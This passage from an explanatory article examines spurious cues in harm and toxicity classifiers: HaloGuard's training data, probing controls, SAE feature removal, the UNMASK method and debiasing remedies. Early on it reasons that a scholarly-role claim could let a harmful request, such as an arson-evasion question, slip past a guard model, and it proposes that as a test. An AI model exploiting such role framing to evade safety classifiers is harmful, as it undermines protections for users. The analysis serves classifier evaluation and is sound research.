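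For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated the harmful prompts into other languages but not the harmless ones. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. To correct this, the developers translated both sets of prompts.

The harmless twins may have a similar imbalance that is harder to see. Their instructions require one of nine legitimate angles, including legal, historical, journalistic and clinical ones, and the point of view of a scholar or a defender. They also name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or incidents. A guard trained on such twins might learn to treat a scholarly or official voice as a sign that a prompt is harmless, replacing a keyword cue with a role cue. It could then pass someone who merely claims to be a researcher and flag an ordinary person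 who asks an innocent question about the same subject. This is an inference from how the developers made the twins, not a measured result.

Some of HaloGuard's other training data work against such a cue, because some harmful prompts claim a research or teaching purpose and many harmless prompts are not twins. But there may not be enough of these prompts to offset it. The source collection contains 155,769 twins and 74,419 records, both harmful and harmless, that use a disguise such as role-play, a claim of authority or a research pretext. If a fifth of those disguised records were harmful prompts posing as scholarship, and scholarly voices occurred only in those prompts and the twins, 91% of the prompts with such a voice would be harmless, compared with 65% of the final dataset.

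Testing this would require sets of four prompts instead of two, so that the speaker's role and the request vary separately:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| No role given | How could someone set a fire that investigators would miss? | How do investigators tell arson from an accident? |
| Scholar's role | I study arson law. How could someone set a fire that investigators would miss? | I study arson law. How do investigators tell arson from an accident? |

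Under a policy that forbids help with arson no matter who asks, the verdict should change between the columns and stay the same between the rows. If the sentence about arson law lowers the score in both columns, the guard has learned the role cue. An ordinary pair can't show this if its harmless half states a scholar's role and its harmful half states none, because the guard could get both verdicts right by responding to either the request or the role.

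## Does the classifier rely on the cue, and does removing it help?

The four prompts about arson can reveal a role cue only if the tester already suspects one. They also don't show how much the cue matters among all the other evidence in real texts, or whether the guard would make fewer mistakes without it. To answer these questions, testers need to find cues they didn't suspect and measure how much the verdict depends on each one.

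### What counting and probing leave open

The search for cues usually starts with counting. A common measure is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding a cue in harmful texts with the odds of finding it in harmless ones. In the invented biology data, "pathogen" occurs in 600 harmful texts and is missing from 400, and it occurs in 10 harmless texts and is missing from 990:

odds ratio = (600/400) ÷ (10/990) = 148.5

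An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. Like recall and the false-positive rate, it doesn't depend on how common harm is. In the laboratory it would be (6/4) ÷ (4,000/5,990), or about 2.2.

Both numbers describe texts and not classifiers, so a filter trained on these data may or may not rely on the word.

Finding the cue in a model's activations doesn't settle the matter either, because a probe may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

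selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large neural network learned the meaningless tags almost as well, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about ELMo. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

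*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this method's assumption that only the probe can supply the answer to a random task. The paper's probe got 74.5% of random tags right, just 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe was highly selective. A random tag still depends on the word it belongs to, and activations contain information about the word. Low selectivity may therefore reflect what is in the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

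A harm probe can also have high selectivity without having learned anything about harm. A probe that has only learned to tell questions from instructions, as some of Wang and colleagues' probes may have done, will do very well on the real labels and no better than chance on labels assigned to texts at random. This makes high selectivity hard to interpret, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

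A control for harm probes should preserve the cue the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the cue is position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the label only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they had learned more than position.

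The same design would work for harm, with source in place of position. A researcher would shuffle the labels within each dataset and compare a probe trained on the real labels with one trained on the shuffled labels. Each dataset would need both harmful and harmless texts, which Wang and colleagues' paired collections did not have. A large gap between the probes would show that the activations contain information about harm, but not that an existing classifier uses it.

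### Nudging a toxicity classifier

A more direct approach is to change something inside the classifier and see how this affects the score. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) did this with a version of Detoxify in *Towards Procedural Fairness*. Detoxify's developer had trained that version on more than 1.8 million comments, using a method intended to reduce false alarms on harmless comments that mention identity groups.

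The researchers wanted to know how the classifier used sentiment. To represent very negative sentiment, they put 100 adjectives into the sentence "They are ___", as in "They are terrible", and averaged the activations of 50 of these sentences. This gave a vector v. If s(h) is the classifier's score before the sigmoid, the effect of a tiny step towards v is

sensitivity = ∇s(h) · v

where ∇s(h) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. For a linear probe this is simply w · v, the same for every text. In a non-linear classifier it varies, so they computed it for 1,000 random tweets and recorded the share for which it was positive. They repeated this with 100 versions of v.

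For the label "toxicity", the average share was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for moderately negative ones, and zero for neutral and positive ones. It was 0.88 for profanities and zero for random tweets. This pattern is desirable, since hostile comments are usually negative. But when the researchers replaced "they" with the names of groups, the classifier became sensitive to neutral adjectives for some labels, and in some cases even to positive ones, so a step towards sentences that praised a group could raise the score. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the group names influenced the classifier more than sentiment did.

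This is evidence that the classifier depends on group names, even though its training was supposed to reduce that dependence. However, the measure counts only the sign of the effect, so a step that raises the score slightly counts as much as one that raises it a lot. It also doesn't measure how many real comments the classifier misclassifies.

### Deleting features that people judge irrelevant

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed a classifier's dependence on gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label them all correctly by detecting gender alone.

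They then estimated how much the classifier's performance depended on each SAE feature and found 67 that mattered. They read texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data with the features still removed.

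They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy among these four groups. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* with two larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Pythia, from Marks and colleagues, and for the Gemma models, from Yin and colleagues.

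| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| Features removed, then classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 91.9% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Removal alone worked much less well on the Gemma models, and an invented example suggests why. Suppose a classifier labels someone a nurse if this score is above zero:

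score = 3 × female + 1 × nurse − 2

Here "female" and "nurse" are each 1 or 0. The rule is right for everyone in the training data, but it mislabels female professors and male nurses. Removing the gender term leaves 1 × nurse − 2, which is always negative, so the rule now labels everyone a professor. It still gives nurses higher scores than professors, but the remaining weight and constant were only right in combination with the gender term. Retraining without gender can produce 4 × nurse − 2, which is right for all four groups. This requires no new data, because the classifier can no longer use gender as a substitute for the nurse term.

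So removing a cue may reveal a good classifier that needs recalibrating. A researcher who stopped after removal would underestimate what the activations contain.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, but a person must judge which features are irrelevant. That is fairly easy when the task is to predict profession and the cue is gender, but harder for hate speech, as Ramponi and Tonelli's annotators found. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the selection, for instance by choosing the features that most affect a probe for gender. Somebody must still decide first that gender is the cue to remove.

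### How UNMASK tests a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava also automated the search for cues. Their method, UNMASK, starts from the training texts. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on about 269,000 public comments from the CivilComments-WILDS dataset. The dataset's labels record whether a comment is toxic and which of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, it mentions. UNMASK doesn't use the identity labels.

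GPT-4o reads the comments in batches of 40, without their toxicity labels, and proposes up to five recurring patterns per batch that shouldn't matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a Python rule that is either true or false of any text. For example, a rule might be true if the text contains "idiot" or "stupid". Because each rule is code, it always returns the same result for the same text, and the later steps can reuse it.

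GPT-4o produced 1,695 candidate rules from a sample of 5,000 comments. Merging duplicates and repairing or discarding faulty code left 223. UNMASK then applies Fisher's exact test to each rule. The test uses the same four counts as the odds ratio to calculate how probable such a lopsided table would be if the cue and the label were unrelated.

Testing 223 rules against two labels takes 446 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 22 would be significant by chance even if no rule predicted either label. UNMASK therefore corrects for the number of tests, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeats the test on a held-out part of the sample. It also drops any rule that is true of more than 90% of the texts with a given label, on the assumption that such a feature is part of the category's definition. It keeps ten of the remaining rules, favouring those that predict the label strongly and apply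 to many texts.

"Pathogen" would easily pass these filters, since it has an odds ratio of 148.5 and appears in 60% of the harmful texts. But the filters test only the data, not the classifier. UNMASK next checks how often the classifier wrongly predicts the label associated with the cue, both when the cue is present and when it is absent. For "pathogen", this would compare the false-positive rate on the 10 harmless texts that contain the word with the rate on the other 990. A higher rate on the 10 would suggest that the classifier relies on the word, but those texts might also resemble harmful ones in other ways.

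The decisive step is to edit texts. GPT-4o rewrites a text so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same, and its instructions forbid simply swapping in a synonym. The Python rule confirms that the cue has gone. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, then judges the label of the new version without knowing what it is supposed to be. If the edit passes, UNMASK computes the shift in the classifier's prediction:

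Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If deleting "pathogen" lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.55, as in the opening example, the shift is −35 percentage points. A classifier counts as relying on a cue if the average drop is more than 3 points and is statistically significant. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label, including 49 of the 50 edited comments.

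### Ten cues for toxicity

Both classifiers relied on all ten cues that UNMASK selected from the comments. The table gives the average shift in the predicted probability of toxicity, in percentage points.

| Cue | Contains identity terms? | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | no | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | yes | −52.1 | −51.0 |
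| Terms for racism or supremacy | yes | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | yes | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | yes | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | no | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | yes | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | yes | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | no | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | no | −24.3 | −28.4 |

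Six of the rules contain identity terms, and together they cover six of the eight identities labelled in the dataset, all except "male" and "female". That is a good result for a method that never used those labels. A simple ranking by PMI did much worse, because its top ten words were all insults.

The sizes of the shifts are less certain, because when a comment contains several of the ten cues, the editor removes them together and UNMASK attributes the whole shift to each one. Suppose a comment contains both a racial term and "idiot", and its score falls from 0.95 to 0.25 when both are removed. UNMASK records −70 points for each, though removing the racial term alone might have lowered the score only to 0.85. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shifts are upper bounds on what each cue contributes. In a stricter test on BERT, which removed one cue and left the others in place, all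 ten cues except interjections still passed. It is therefore fairly certain that BERT reacts to identity terms, but these results do not establish that those terms alone have an effect of 43 to 52 points.

An edit can also change how toxic a text is without changing its label. As Nejadgholi and colleagues explain, the original Civil Comments labels record the share of annotators who called a comment toxic. If an edit lowers that share from 90% to 60%, a yes-or-no label with a cut-off at one half remains "toxic", but a classifier that predicted the share perfectly would lower its score by 30 points. Deleting "idiot" from an insult, or the name of the group it attacks, could easily have this effect.

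A test of reliance can't show that a cue is irrelevant, because that depends on the rule the classifier enforces. This matters most for derogatory terms, which caused the largest shift, 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava count these terms among their "spurious features", but under most rules against toxic comments, calling someone an idiot is part of the offence. The shift shows that the classifiers rely on such words, which is what most moderators would want.

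### A control that found no reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on BERT classifiers for film reviews, to check that it doesn't find reliance everywhere. On each of two datasets, it selected ten sets of sentiment words, such as "superb" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough texts to test five sets on one dataset and eight on the other. None of the thirteen passed, and the average shifts were only −0.3 and −0.7 points.

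This result is useful evidence that editing alone doesn't produce large shifts. The researchers' explanation is less convincing. They say they expected the result because sentiment words express what the task measures. By that reasoning, derogatory terms should also have shown no effect in the toxicity test, since they express toxicity.

A simpler explanation is that the edited reviews still contained plenty of other evidence. Reviews in the larger dataset average 231 tokens. If an editor removes "superb" from a glowing review and keeps the review positive, a classifier can reach the same score from the remaining praise. A shift near zero therefore means that the classifier didn't need the cue, but it may still have used the cue when it was there.

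A test with too few edited texts can also miss a classifier's reliance on a cue. UNMASK's strongest cue for contradiction between two sentences was a word such as "always" in one and "never" in the other, with an odds ratio of 10. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the test's criteria for relying on it, but only 27 pairs of texts were available. The average shift was −7.4 points, more than twice the required minimum, and UNMASK estimates that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The two models also differ less than the earlier comparison suggests, since both relied on negation words such as "never" and differed only on three rarer cues.

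### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

Once a developer knows which cues a classifier relies on, the same rules can help repair it. One method keeps the language model fixed and retrains only the last layer, which turns the model's activations into a classification. For each cue, the developer groups the training texts by whether the cue is present and what the label is, then takes the same number of texts from each group.

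Splitting the biology data by label and by whether a text contains "pathogen" gives four groups, of 600, 10, 400 and 990 texts. The balanced set would take 10 from each, the size of the smallest group, so its odds ratio would be (10/10) ÷ (10/10) = 1. The word no longer predicts the label in this set, so relying on it does not help the classifier fit the labels. Balancing serves the same purpose as mirrored pairs of harmful and harmless texts, but the developer doesn't have to write new ones. However, it leaves 1,960 of the 2,000 texts unused. Such a small set is more workable for training only the last layer, which has few weights to fit, than for training a whole model.

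Like training on varied data, this method can succeed only if the activations already contain the evidence that should replace the cue.

Ravuru and Srivastava measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups of comments, toxic and harmless ones for each of eight identities. For comparison they quote a result from earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who used the same kind of retraining with groups that people had labelled by hand. These are the figures for BERT:

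| Treatment | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| Last layer retrained, groups from UNMASK's cues | 71.8% |
| Last layer retrained, hand-labelled groups | 70.1% |
| Last layer retrained, groups from the ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% |
| Product of experts, using UNMASK's cues | 66.0% |
| Linear erasure of UNMASK's cues | 65.4% |

UNMASK's groups worked about as well as the hand-labelled ones. The 1.7-point difference is too small to show that UNMASK's groups were better, since its result varied by about 1.9 points between training runs. Matching hand-labelled groups is still valuable, because having people record every identity mentioned in a large dataset is expensive. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, which means about 16 more errors per 1,000 comments.

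It is less clear that the gain came from ignoring identity terms. The untreated classifier did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, catching 59.0% of them and missing about 41%. The usual complaint about identity terms, however, is that they cause false alarms. Toxic comments are a minority in the original data but make up half of each balanced set. Retraining on such a set will tend to make a classifier flag more comments of every kind, which would raise recall in the worst group and lower average accuracy, as happened here.

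The groups based on PMI help separate the two explanations because they also balance toxic and harmless comments, but without using identity. They raised worst-group accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 12.9 for UNMASK. The remaining 7.1 points may come from balancing identity terms, but the PMI result varied by nearly 7 points between runs, so this split is only a rough estimate. Lowering the untreated classifier's threshold until its average accuracy also fell to 91.0% would give a cleaner comparison.

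Last-layer retraining also failed on another task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where it lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Yet in a separate measurement, probably on the same task, it reduced the average shift from removing cues by 62%. A classifier can thus depend less on its cues and still become less accurate on its worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues for contradiction are spread over all three possible labels in ways that retraining a single layer can't correct. The smaller shift may also mean only that the retrained classifier gives less extreme probabilities.

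### Erasing a direction

Linear erasure changes the activations instead of the training data. If u is a direction of length 1 that carries information about a cue, erasure replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − (u · h) u

The new vector has no component along u, so no linear classifier can get any information from that direction. With several cues, the procedure removes several directions.

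Erasing the cue's direction, u, may also remove part of the signal for harm, because harm may lie partly along u. Suppose u and v both have length 1, v represents toxicity, and u · v = 0.6. Erasing u leaves a part of v with length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so the toxicity signal shrinks by a fifth. The loss grows as the two directions get closer, and if they coincide, erasure removes the signal completely.

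On the toxic comments, this treatment still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 65.4%. In the film reviews, however, words like "superb" are the substance of the task, and erasing their directions lowered accuracy on the longer reviews from 92.1% to 72.2%. On the sentence pairs, erasure lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Fomin's attempt to remove the directions that identify a prompt's source, one of the remedies that failed across 18 datasets, may have failed for the same reason.

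### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

Another remedy, called product of experts, trains the main classifier alongside a simple one that has access only to the cues. In its basic form, it multiplies their probabilities during training:

p_combined(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_cue(label)

Suppose the cue model gives comments with a certain group name a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and the main classifier starts at 0.5. The combined probability is 0.9. For a toxic comment, the error is 0.1, so training barely raises the main classifier's score. For a harmless comment, the error is 0.9, so training lowers the score sharply. If nine in ten comments with the name are toxic, these increases and decreases cancel out, and training doesn't push the main classifier to give the name any weight. After training, the developer discards the cue model.

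Worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, better than no treatment but worse than the 69.3% that the same training achieved with cues from the PMI ranking. The results for individual groups show why. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's version with the average of three versions that used simpler ways of finding cues. For comments mentioning each of the eight identities, UNMASK's version wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments, with accuracy 0.1 to 6.1 points higher, but missed more toxic ones, with accuracy 0.9 to 5.9 points lower.

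This makes sense if group names are part of the evidence for an attack. Reducing a name's weight lowers the score of every comment that contains it, so some harmless comments and some toxic ones fall below the threshold.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the platform. It may be for a forum where gay users complain that the filter deletes their posts about ordinary life, but a service that exists to protect those users from harassment might prefer the opposite. The treatment made accuracy more even across the 16 groups but did not raise the average, which was 77.6% with this treatment and 77.7% without any.

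### An experiment that separates reliance from error

These results still mix two questions: how much of a shift is unjustified, and whether a treatment improves a classifier's decisions or only changes its scores.

For the unjustified part, researchers could ask several people to rate each comment before and after an edit that removes a single cue:

excess reliance = drop in the classifier's score − drop in the share of people who call the comment toxic

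If removing a group's name lowers the classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.45 and the share of raters who call the comment toxic from 85% to 75%, the excess drop in the score is 45 − 10 = 35 points. Removing "idiot" might lower both by nearly the same amount, leaving an excess close to zero. The editors should work on harmless comments as well as toxic ones, because a harmless mention of a group should get a low score with or without the name. They should also reword some comments while leaving the cue in place, to measure how much the score changes when it shouldn't. The comparison assumes that raters apply the platform's rule, since their own reactions to a group's name could otherwise hide the problem.

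Researchers could judge a treatment by computing AUC separately for the comments that mention each group, using comments from a source not used to train the classifier. A higher AUC after treatment would mean the classifier had become better at telling abuse from harmless mentions. If AUC stayed the same while false alarms fell and misses rose, the treatment would have done no more for those comments than changing the threshold could.

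Even this experiment would cover only the cues that someone had found. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that executable rules can't express topic or style. A rule can count exclamation marks or look for the phrase "I study", but it can't detect a scholarly tone, which HaloGuard may have learned from its harmless twins to treat as a sign that a text is harmless.

Approximating a topic with a list of words can give a false result. Suppose a biology filter reacts to anything about epidemics, and the rule checks for "virus", "pandemic" and "infection". An editor removes those words from a news report but leaves a description of full hospitals and closed schools. The edited report passes the check, but the filter's score stays high because the report is still about an epidemic. The UNMASK result would wrongly be that the filter doesn't rely on the cue. SAE features can respond to a topic whatever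 words express it, so a search like that of Marks and colleagues might find this cue. But no simple program could then confirm that an edit had removed the topic, so people would have to check the edited texts.
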